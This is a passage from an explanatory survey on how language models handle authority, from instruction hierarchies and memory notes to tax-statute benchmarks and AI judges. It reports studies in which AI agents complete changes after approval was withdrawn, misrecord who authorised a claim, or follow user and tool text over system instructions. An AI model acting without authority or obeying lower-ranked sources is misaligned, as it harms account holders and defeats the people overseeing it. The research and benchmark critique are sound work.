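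An officer can have the power to do something she is forbidden to do. Suppose an association's rules let its treasurer, Ana, sign contracts on its behalf. The board tells her to order nothing more from a certain printer, but she signs a contract with the printer, which doesn't know about the instruction. The association has to pay, and Ana has broken her duty to the board. The board had reason to forbid the contract because her signature would bind the association.

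Ability is different again. It covers what someone can physically do, such as press a button that makes the software release money. The three come apart in Ana's and Ben's cases:

| Act | Able to do it? | Permitted? | Has the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves a large payment in February | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana signs the forbidden printing contract in February | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana wants to approve a payment in February but is locked out of the software | No | Yes | Yes |
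| Ben approves a large payment | Yes | No | No |
| Ana approves a large payment on 5 March | Yes | No | No |
| A trainee signs approval forms for practice | Yes | Yes | No |

The last answer for 5 March concerns the association's own rules. Under the general law, a contract that Ana signs that day may still bind the association if the supplier has dealt with her for years and hasn't heard of her dismissal. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Past dealings are then part of the legal condition for having a power, rather than just a correlate of it. To answer questions about Ana's authority, a model therefore has to distinguish those about the association's rules from those about contract law.

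### A formal model of power and ability

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation on two levels. The operational level is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and each act uses up some tokens and produces others. The marking M records where the tokens are. Person a can perform act t, written can_M(a, t), if the diagram assigns t to a and the tokens t requires are present.

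The institutional level is a set I of the positions now in force, such as pow(a, t), a power, and duty(a, t), a duty. Rules specify which acts switch a position on or off. After act t, the new set is

I′ = (I \ Deact(t)) ∪ Act(t),

which removes the positions that t ends and adds the ones it creates.

Their main example is a broker who holds goods for an owner and has the power to sell them. If the owner instructs him to sell, he also has a duty to do so. If he then goes bankrupt, his power ends and a creditor gains the power to seize the goods. But the goods are still in the broker's shop, so he is still able to sell them. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. The opposite mismatch occurs if the creditor takes the goods while the broker still has a duty to sell them.

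Changing the rules in this model provably never changes what anyone is able to do, so ending a power and ending the matching ability take separate steps. The vote of 1 March removed pow(Ana, approve), Ana's power to approve payments, from the set, but she was still able to approve them until somebody closed her account.

In the model, the set I depends only on the initial positions, the rules and the sequence of acts. A learner that has all three can calculate who holds which power on any date, even if nobody has written it down. A payment log isn't enough, because it leaves out the acts that end a treasurer's term.

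The model represents duties but not permission as a separate concept, so it can't express that Ana had the power to sign the printing contract but was forbidden to use it. Its rules also switch positions on and off regardless of who performs the act. If the diagram let Ben perform the act "dismiss", Ana would lose her power in the model, even though Ben has no power to dismiss anyone. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that they don't settle whether an act by someone without the power has its intended effect. Jones and Sergot's formula handles this case better because it specifies whose act counts.

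### Why an office is hard to learn

Suppose that in six years as treasurer, Ana approved payments on Fridays and always questioned taxi fares. A model trained only on the records of those years couldn't distinguish the powers of her office from her habits. When Hugo succeeds her and approves payments on Tuesdays, only the rule that the treasurer approves payments still holds.

Text about other associations describes many treasurers who work differently but have similar powers, which helps a model distinguish the office from its holder's habits. A general rule about treasurers stored in a model's weights can therefore stay correct for years, but the names of office holders soon go out of date.

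Suppose a quarter of treasurers leave their posts each year, and a model's training text correctly named every treasurer at the time. Two years later the model would be right about only about 56% of them (0.75²), and nothing in its training text would show which ones.

Offices also change hands abruptly. Hugo has all the treasurer's powers on his first morning, before he has approved anything, just as the son of Hart's King Rex can make law before anyone has obeyed him. A model that relied on past approvals would be most confident that Ana had those powers at the end of her term, and would still be confident in the first days after her dismissal. The post may also be vacant, with nobody exercising its powers. A log of approvals would then contain nothing about them, although the post still exists.

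### Instructions with an assigned rank

Developers already assign something like offices to the sources of a language model's input. A chat model typically receives a system message from whoever runs the application, a message from the user, and text returned by tools such as a search engine. Developers train models to follow the system message when it conflicts with the user's message, and the user's message when it conflicts with a tool's output. This ordering is called an instruction hierarchy. The same sentence should have more or less authority depending on which source it is labeled as coming from, so these conflicts test whether a model acts on assigned authority.

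*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey the system message when it conflicts with the user's message over harmless formatting choices. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five, or one might ask for English and the other for French. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, and put each constraint in the system message half the time. The six models, all from 2024, followed a single constraint in 75% to 91% of cases. When constraints conflicted, they obeyed the system message in only 10% to 46% of cases on average, depending on the model.

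The researchers then put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing. A CEO required one thing and an intern another, or a paper in *Nature* disagreed with a personal blog, or 90% of experts disagreed with a minority. The table gives the share of responses that followed the higher-ranking source, counting only those that satisfied exactly one of the two constraints:

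| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies absorbed in pretraining influence models more than system and user labels do. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Because the researchers swapped the two constraints between the sources, a model that ignored the sources would score 50%. Qwen's 54.0% is therefore close to no effect, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the CEO. Qwen's 14.4% shows a strong preference for the user, whom it followed about six times as often as the system message. That preference might be explained by the user's message containing the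 task, or by its coming last.

An earlier version of *Control Illusion* (2025) labelled two constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the user's message which one took priority. Obedience to the higher-ranking constraint rose from 14.2% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 42.7% to 80.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Stating the priority without the labels helped much less, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell slightly, to 40.2%. These models could often apply a ranking when the input stated both the rule and what it applied to, but they did not reliably infer the ranking from the kind of message.

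Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text is written than on how it is labeled. In Ana's case, a model like this might be influenced by a message that reads like a treasurer's, whoever sent it.

Changing a model's internal activity can also make it obey the system message. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) strengthened the internal values computed from the system's constraint and weakened those computed from the user's. In one setting, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's obedience to the system message from 4.9% to 92.0%. But the researchers' program had to mark which text was privileged, so the result shows that the model can follow the system's constraint, but not that it can identify which constraint has authority.

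### Expertise and office

Several other studies compare kinds of social standing. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* reports that three small models, answering medical questions after reading a wrong hint, followed the hint more often when its supposed author seemed to have more authority, though no prompt had given them a ranking.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern for pairs of models working together. Telling a model about its partner's credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience, produced an asymmetry of only 6%, which could easily be chance. Calling one partner the junior trainee and the other the senior expert, and stating whose judgment took precedence, produced an asymmetry of 35%.

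Such studies mostly measure how persuasive a source is, not what it has the power to do. A doctor's opinion is evidence about an illness whether or not she works at the hospital, but only a doctor with the right post there can discharge a patient. The roles in *Belief in Authority* (2026) that look most like offices, such as judge, foreman and manager, influenced models less than other kinds of authority did. This needn't be a mistake, since a judge's power to bind the parties to a case doesn't let her settle other questions by giving an opinion on them.

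### More ranks, and where obedience fails

Newer models often do much better with the basic hierarchy. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations, whose overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the configurations gave the system priority over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user priority over a tool's output in 69.6%.

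Real organisations have more than three ranks. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) numbered each instruction and told models to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. Their 853 tasks had up to twelve ranks. The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the latest ones may do better.

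The scoring was also strict, because a model passed only if it followed every instruction that should have prevailed. Each programming task had about six such instructions. A model that followed each one 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.87⁶ ≈ 43% of these tasks. The effect of adding ranks is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues went from six ranks and no conflicts to twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts, keeping the number of prevailing instructions the same, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

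They also changed how the prompt expressed the ranks, so that a higher number took priority, but kept the order of the instructions the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about eight percentage points lower on the programming tasks, though some other models improved. In another test, they moved each number up or down by at most three, again without changing the order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a model that represented only who outranks whom should not be affected by such changes.

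When a model obeys the wrong instruction, it may have overlooked the right one, ranked the two wrongly, or ranked them correctly but failed to act on the ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to distinguish these failures. In its tests, up to eight harmless exchanges separated a system instruction from a conflicting user request. With no exchanges between them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly. As the conversation grew, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction. Written reasoning isn't a perfect record of what a model computes, so the diagnosis is approximate.

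Another of their experiments tested recognising a rank separately from acting on it. The system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The share of answers that obeyed the system message fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of exchanges between the two messages rose from one to eight. But when the researchers asked the model directly whether the messages conflicted, or whether its answer broke the instruction, it was almost always right. The model had the information but didn't reliably act on it, much as the models in the car-wash experiment registered a constraint and then ignored it. When Kariyappa and Suh had three models check for such conflicts as a separate step, the better type of check removed between 81% and 99% of failures to follow formatting rules.

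### Authority that changes during a task

In the experiments so far, an instruction keeps its rank throughout, but Ana loses her authority while work is under way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what AI agents do in such situations. The agents had 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes through software services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the facts it depended on.

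In one version, the agent received no signal. In another, a notice told it what had changed. In a third, it received no notice but could check the current status with a tool. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority. Claude Fable 5 has totals below 36 because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it checked |
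|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The numbers in the first column are high partly because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. In the other 22 runs, an agent had no way to find out that it had lost its authority. In the 14 runs where it could have found out, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

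When a notice told them that an approval had been withdrawn, the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never went ahead, so they could apply the rule that a withdrawn approval no longer counts. Without a notice, they often didn't know about the withdrawal. When they had the status tool, they could check for themselves, but only GPT-5.6 Sol routinely did so. Knowing that authority can lapse is of little use to an agent that doesn't check. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it sent the change along with its preparations, before any notice could have reached it.

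Santos-Grueiro also found that a standard way of scoring agents takes no account of authority. He took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing test, and withdrew the account holder's permission just before the agent changed anything. Four of the five models still made the change in all three runs. All twelve of these runs got full marks under the official scoring, which depends only on the final state of the database. Training on that score would reward authorised and unauthorised changes equally.

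### Losing track of who authorised what

Agents that work over many sessions keep notes, and a note can record a claim without recording who made it. Suppose an agent reads in a third party's report that a user lives in Seattle and writes down "The user lives in Seattle". Later it updates the user's profile from the note, although only the user could authorise that change. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. It is an error even if the claim is true, because the agent treats the claim as something the user said.

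The study used 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one it comes from the user and in the other from a source that can't authorise its later use. The study tested seven methods of writing notes with seven models, and authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only by omitting all the claims at issue.

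On average, the agents omitted 74% of the claims that lacked authority, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and turned 17.8% into notes that implied too much authority. So when an agent kept such a claim, it misrepresented the claim's standing about two times in three.

The researchers next gave models ready-made notes and a task that depended on them. The table compares how often models took an action when the original source hadn't authorised it and when it had:

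| What the note contained | Took the action without authority | Took the action with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in ordinary words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the two rates are almost the same, as expected, because the notes no longer contain the difference between the two cases. More surprisingly, in the second row, where the notes do state the source, the models still took two in five of the unauthorised actions. They had the information they needed but often failed to draw the conclusion about authority from it. A label stating that conclusion nearly solved the problem without making the models less useful.

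People didn't have to write the labels by hand. In a further test, a model identified which message supported each note, and a fixed rule assigned the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across the 350 cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The model learned to find each note's source, but the researchers supplied the rule that assigned a status based on that source.

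That rule treats whatever the user says as authorised. This is reasonable for a user's own address or preferences, but it wouldn't work for an office. If Ben told the association's agent that he was now the treasurer, the agent would correctly record that the statement came from the user and label it authorised, even though Ben has no power to appoint himself.

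## Applying written law and policy to cases

The association's rulebook would show that Ben can't appoint himself treasurer. Researchers have given models a text of this kind, usually a tax statute or a company policy, along with the facts of a case, and tested how the models apply it. If the text is complete, a missing rule can't explain a wrong answer.

### From a statute to a tax bill

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) analyses a short case from SARA, a set of American tax problems that several benchmarks reuse. Alice and her spouse file a joint return for 2017, and their taxable income is $42,876. The question is whether they owe $7,208 under section 1(a)(ii) of the tax code.

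1. Alice meets the conditions in section 7703, so she counts as married. Because she and her spouse file together, they belong to the category that section 1(a) covers.
2. Section 1(a) divides incomes into five bands. Theirs falls in the second, which runs from $36,900 to $89,150.
3. Section 1(a) imposes a tax on everyone in its category, so the couple have a duty to pay.
4. In the second band, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of income above $36,900. That comes to 5,535 + 0.28 × (42,876 − 36,900) = $7,208.28, or $7,208 in whole dollars, so the answer is yes.

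The first two steps classify facts under legal terms, and the duty appears only in the third. Searle would call section 7703 a constitutive rule, because it determines who counts as married, and the rule that creates the duty to pay a regulative rule.

Classification is often harder than this. In a case from *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), Alice's husband, Harold, died in February 2016, and she continued to keep a home for their son. For 2017 she counts as a "surviving spouse", who pays tax at the rates for married couples. To qualify, she must have lost her husband in one of the two previous years, must not have remarried, and must maintain a home for a dependent. The term "surviving spouse" doesn't appear in the facts, so a model has to work out that it applies to her.

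A taxpayer's filing status affects the tax owed. Under SARA's version of the statute, an unmarried head of household with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056, while a surviving spouse with the same income owes $20,165 + 0.31 × ($97,407 − $89,150), or about $22,725.

### Direct answers and logic programs

DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues' benchmark, contains 6,232 tasks: 376 on federal tax, 300 on airline baggage fees, 242 on immigration appeals and 5,314 on state housing law. Models either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. In some runs, the prompt contained examples of such programs.

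The published scores come from small sets of hard cases. The table shows three of the eight general-purpose models. The first two columns of scores give the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct amount. The last column gives a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, and random guessing would score about 50.

| Model and method | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Yes-or-no tax questions |
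|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 33.5% | 37.8% | 59.5 |
| o3, program | 44.4% | 18.5% | 32.3 |
| o3, program with examples | 15.2% | 90.8% | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1, direct | 15.9% | 28.4% | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.1, program | 44.0% | 40.2% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.1, program with examples | 33.1% | 52.3% | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 41.2% | 6.2% | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | 21.9% | 5.7% | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program with examples | 21.6% | 85.8% | 28.7 |

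On tax amounts, o3 scored 44.4%, the best of these eight models, and a specialised coding model scored 45.8%. The set has only 35 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for o3's score runs from about 29% to 60%.

The way the researchers chose the hard cases also favours direct answers, because it selected problems on which programs had already failed. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two programs each for every problem, and marked a problem as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. People then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. The scoring also counts a program that doesn't run as a wrong answer, which helps explain how some scores fell far below 50. Still, Kimi K2, which played no part in the selection, also scored higher on the yes-or-no tax questions when it answered directly (68.4) than when it wrote programs without examples (52.7).

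Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt at a program. For tax amounts, when the prompt had no examples, 52% of the errors were in the facts the models had encoded, such as a taxpayer's filing status or who depended on whom. Another 35% came from using the wrong rule and 13% from miscalculation. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from using the wrong rule.

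Models have more trouble finding the relevant rules when a text combines several sources. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested eleven models on scenarios that each depended on five rules out of 200. Mixing rules from different sources lowered the share of relevant rules the models found by about 12 percentage points on average.

A model may also mistake one kind of rule for another. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model sorted 443 rules from institutional policies and labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Its overall accuracy was 86.9%, while a simple classifier that counted words and looked for a few deontic markers reached 90.3%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other rules from the same collection. Even so, the small model's score is no evidence that it had learned more about permission than cues in the wording.

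### Rules that leave the answer open

The jump in the baggage scores may have little to do with reasoning. The airline lets some passengers check two bags free, and free bags have a higher weight limit before a surcharge applies. The policy text doesn't specify which bags are free. Xiao and Cai describe a first-class passenger who pays $1,019 in total if the second and third items travel free, but $949 if the second and fifth do, because the fifth weighs 69 pounds. The answer key uses the cheaper combination, so a model that picked the other one would be marked wrong without having broken any stated rule.

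This ambiguity is common. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) found that 94 of 300 baggage cases had two or three answers consistent with the rules. DeonticBench's program for one baggage case searches for the lowest total, so the example programs may well have shown the models a convention that the policy doesn't state. That would explain much of o3's rise from 37.8% to 90.8%.

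Nair and colleagues had one model translate the policy into logic and added an instruction to choose the cheapest combination. Four other models then extracted the facts of each case, and a solver worked out the answer. Three of the four scored between 94% and 100%, whereas none had scored above 38% when working from the policy text. On income tax, all four scored 31% with the translated rules. Such different models are unlikely to have made the same number of mistakes in reading the facts, so the errors probably came from the translation.

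Company policies have similar gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses a shop's rule that a tool may be used only "once per order". The rule doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. An employee could ask the manager, but a test that accepts only one answer marks the other reading wrong.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

DeonticBench supplies a reference program with every problem. The researchers generated these programs with o3 and kept only those that ran and gave the right answer. Experts checked a sample. Xiao and Cai found faults in 20 of the 618 programs they screened.

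In one case, Alice supports her father, Bob. She is entitled to two exemptions of $2,000, one for herself and one for him. The program omits hers and counts Bob's twice, so it still produces the correct total of $4,000. If Alice had no dependents, the same program would give her no exemption.

The program for the couple with $42,876 has a different fault. It leaves out the lower limits of the third and fourth income bands, so it places the couple in the second, third and fourth bands at once and can derive taxes of $7,208, $5,820 and $964. It passes because the test checks only whether the correct tax, $7,208, is among the amounts it can derive.

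A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has classified people correctly. Better evidence would come from changing one fact at a time, such as whether Bob is a dependent or whether Alice is married, and checking that the answer changes as the statute requires.

### Newer results

The scores from April 2026 are already out of date. In June, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file and let models search it, run calculations and check their work. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%. Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, at 77.1%, up from 52.8% when it received the whole statute in its prompt. Some of the gain may come from the calculator rather than better use of the law.

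Several weaker models did worse with the tools. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%. The drop is partly due to slowness, because the researchers counted any attempt not finished within ten minutes as wrong. About a quarter of the open-weight models' attempts with this set of tools ran out of time.

Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.1 answered 28.4% of the hard baggage cases correctly without a program in the April study and 86.3% in the June one.

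In November, Xiao and Cai tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B on 96 of SARA's tax-amount cases, without tools. The original scoring program accepted only eight or nine answers from each model. It deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct tax was zero. After both faults were corrected, the same answers scored 91, 87 and 88.

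These results cover nearly all the cases, not just the hard ones, and the scoring allows an error of about 10%. An answer of $7,900 would pass where the correct tax was $7,208. A second test used 300 tax returns and a much stricter comparison. Its answer key didn't follow the form's instruction to enter zero when a certain subtraction gave a negative result, so models lost marks for following the form. After Xiao and Cai corrected this, GPT6 Luna was right on 87% of the returns, Haiku on 75% and Gemma on 73%. Models can now apply long written rules to most ordinary cases of this kind, though they still make mistakes that would matter to a taxpayer.

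### Statutes that nobody could have memorised

A model given a statute may not use it, because the statute may also have been in its training data. One question in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, is whether a head of household with an income of $97,407 owes $24,056 in tax, but the supplied text omits the tax rates. A model that correctly answers yes must have remembered the rates or guessed.

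In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested an early language model on SARA. With the best prompt, GPT-3 answered 71% of the yes-or-no test questions correctly. When the researchers showed it the nine sections that SARA uses, without their numbers, it identified eight of them. But it did not reliably recall the statute. When asked about a taxpayer's brother without being shown the text, it cited the right category of relative but the wrong subparagraph.

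The researchers therefore wrote statutes out of invented words. In one, section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to her. GPT-3 wrongly answered yes, although portles fall under section 1001(c).

On statutes as simple as this one, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time. Given two worked examples, it was right in all 1,000 trials, but on larger statutes, with three levels of definitions and three options in each definition, it was right only 81% of the time. GPT-3 did about equally well when the researchers rewrote the definitions as numbered sentences, so the legal format wasn't the difficulty.

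In the trials with invented words and no examples, GPT-3 made 2,272 mistakes, and in 2,204 of them it wrongly answered that a provision applied. Every person in the problems did fall under the statute's main term (Alexis, for example, is a rolang), so GPT-3 may have identified that the statute covered the person but not which part did. In real law, that mistake could give someone the right general status for the wrong reason, or the wrong exemption.

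GPT-3 is far behind current models, so this study is now useful mainly for the design of its test. Ozeki and colleagues' made-up verbs and the invented norms in *Reading the Room* also keep models from relying on memory, but neither requires a model to follow nested definitions. The invented statutes are also limited, because they only define terms and impose no duties.

A simple extension would change one number in a real statute. If the rate in the second band were 23% instead of 28%, Alice and her spouse would owe $6,909. A model that still answered $7,208 would be using a memorised version of the statute, or a memorised answer, instead of the text it was given.

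### Predicting a decision and applying a rule

The immigration tasks come closest to comparing models with human decision-makers. The correct answer is the decision of the US Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews immigration officials' decisions. In one case, a guarantor had posted a bond promising that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked, and the person did not appear. The guarantor loses the bond only if the violation is "substantial". Whether it is substantial depends on how serious it was, whether it was accidental, whether the guarantor acted in good faith and what steps the guarantor took to comply. The rules list these factors without weights, so a model has to judge how the office would weigh them.

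A program could predict about 80% of such decisions without applying the rules, by always answering "dismissed", because the office accepted only about 20% of the 6,483 appeals that Dou and colleagues collected. To prevent this, they built a set of 242 cases with equal numbers of each outcome.

However, the outcomes varied by year. Of the 28 hard cases, the office dismissed nine of the eleven from 2022 and accepted twelve of the seventeen from 2023 and 2024. A program that answered "dismissed" for every 2022 case and "accepted" for the rest would get 21 of the 28 right. It would score about 75 on the benchmark's scale, while the best model in the April study scored 71.5.

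Such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the answers, and there is no evidence that the models used it. But the year of a decision doesn't justify the decision, so a score that a model could get by using only the year can't establish that it applied immigration law.

Some legal thinkers have questioned whether law involves anything beyond prediction. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes asked his audience to think like a bad man, who cares nothing about duty but wants to avoid prison and damages. This man wants to predict what the courts will do, and Holmes wrote that such predictions were what he meant by the law. If he was right, a model that reliably predicted rulings would represent the law.

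Hart objected that a judge can't see the law as a prediction of what courts will decide. When she asks whether Tom is legally required to pay Chris, she treats the rule as a reason to act, as Hart's drivers do at a red light. She isn't asking what she will decide, and a forecast of her own ruling wouldn't help her reach it.

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compares courts to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but it can be mistaken, because the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer announced, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

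Hart's objection succeeds against prediction as an account of judging, but it doesn't apply to a lawyer who advises a client about the likely result, or to a model that predicts what a human judge would decide. If models replaced the judges, prediction would become circular, because there would be no independent rulings left to predict.

Predicting rulings and applying the law also overlap more than the debate suggests. When a legislature enacts a new tax band, no past ruling has applied it, so the best way to predict the first ruling is to work out what the statute requires and assume the judge will do the same. A model trained to predict decisions might therefore learn to apply rules, at least where judges follow them closely.

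### Would an AI judge have the right reasons?

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would be deficient even if its decisions matched a good human judge's word for word. He first imagines two judges, a Martian physicist who predicts every ruling from the positions of particles and a "syntax monster" that predicts every ruling from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose each decides that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can cite only particles and the monster only patterns of words, neither of which is even an attempt to justify the order.

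Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that data-driven AI is in the same position, however accurate it becomes, because it decides through correlations. This wouldn't matter for an economic forecast, but people expect a court to decide based on reasons. The standard is deliberately low. Even a judge who applies a bad rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule that requires this" is at least the right kind of reason.

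The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues, by contrast, that once AI judges can write persuasive opinions, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. He asks only that the AI give reasons supporting its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons added afterwards aren't enough, because in many cases the law could support several outcomes, and one is right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons.

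Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that this objection doesn't apply to human judges, even though their decisions depend on neurons, which contain no legal reasons either. On this account, people's reasons belong to conscious thought, which isn't reducible to the activity of neurons, whereas an algorithm is reducible to the electrical activity in its circuits.

This answer is hard to defend. If a physical description of a brain doesn't settle whether a judge has reasons, a statistical description of a model shouldn't settle whether the model has them. Calling a model a predictor describes its training but, as with Othello-GPT, doesn't tell us what it learned to compute. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also says that the argument would hold even if AI systems were conscious, so consciousness alone can't distinguish a human judge who follows a rule mechanically from a machine that does the same.

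A model that writes and runs a logic program is a further difficulty for the argument. A correct program derives Alice's tax from the band her income falls in, and that derivation can be given to her as the reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the model wrote the program by statistical means. But people also learn statutes by processes that aren't legal reasoning, and they can still apply what they have learned.

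The argument is much stronger as an objection to judging a model by its outcomes alone. The program that counted Bob twice reached the right total for the wrong reasons. Volokh's test might not catch this, because a model could attach a flawless explanation to the same total. Catching it would require checking that the stated reasons determined the result.

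## When status has to be supplied from outside the model

The tax problems include every fact a model needs, such as whether Alice is married. But a model that handles an association's payments may lack the one fact that decides a case, such as the result of a vote. It then can't reliably determine who has authority, however well it applies the rules.

### Same evidence, different authority

Suppose Ana asks to approve a large payment on 5 March, and either the board has dismissed her or the motion to dismiss her failed. A system that has only the rulebook and the payment log gets the same evidence in both cases. If it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, it must be wrong in one of them, as in the earlier argument from Searle's theory.

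Answering at random doesn't help. If the system answers "yes" with probability p, it is right with probability 1 − p in the first version and p in the second. When the two versions are equally likely, its overall chance of being right is ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½ for any p.

*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and its converse. The converse is that if situations that produce the same evidence always have the same correct answer, then some rule gets every one of them right. It does not guarantee that any particular model has learned such a rule.

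The proof applies to any system, however it works. Given only the log, a hand-written program containing the whole rulebook would fail in the same way as a neural network, and so would a human auditor. If the line of the minutes that records the vote is added, the evidence differs between the two versions, and even a very simple program can get both right. The failure comes from missing information, so the proof is not evidence that learned models can't represent authority.

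The figure of one half applies only when the two versions are equally likely. If dismissals are rare, a system that always answers "yes" can score well while being wrong about every dismissed treasurer.

The proof also requires the evidence to be identical. If Ana's emails mention handing over the books, a system that reads them can do better than chance. A system could decline to answer, which avoids the error but leaves someone else to decide about the payment.

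### Adding the missing facts

Li and colleagues tested language models on cases of this kind in experiments published in September 2026. In one task, a settings file determined which private data a program removed from its logs. The current version covered login details but not cookies, and a newer version covered both. The newer version was authoritative only if a publishing service had accepted it. The model was supposed to adopt it in the half of cases where the service had accepted it, and leave the file unchanged in the half where the service had rejected it.

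There were four tasks of this type, each with several variations, and two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. This gave 32 runs for each kind of input:

| What the models received | Cases resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Both versions of the file, but not the service's decision | 0 of 32 |
| The same, plus raw receipts showing the decision | 32 of 32 |
| The same, plus those facts in a typed record with labelled fields | 32 of 32 |

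The test was built so that no system could reliably resolve the cases without the service's decision. A model that always guessed the same way would still have been right about half the time. The models scored zero because they declined to choose, which the scoring counted as a failure to resolve the case. They never adopted an unauthorised version, and declining was sensible given the information they had.

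The perfect scores show that these models could use a fact about authority when someone supplied it, at least in a simple task. The construction didn't guarantee those scores, because the models still had to read the receipts and apply the rule about publication.

A separate planning test shows that supplying the facts isn't always enough. Models in a shared workspace had to propose whether to publish a piece of work. The table shows how often each model proposed publishing in the eight situations where nobody had authorised it:

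| Model | Raw receipts | Typed records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Both formats contained the same facts, so the proof doesn't predict any difference between them. But the layout changed how the two models used those facts, in opposite directions. Eight situations make a small sample, but a change from eight unsafe proposals to none is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek's zero is less impressive than it looks, because the model gave no usable decision in seven of the eight situations. It also gave none in four of the eight situations where publishing was authorised.

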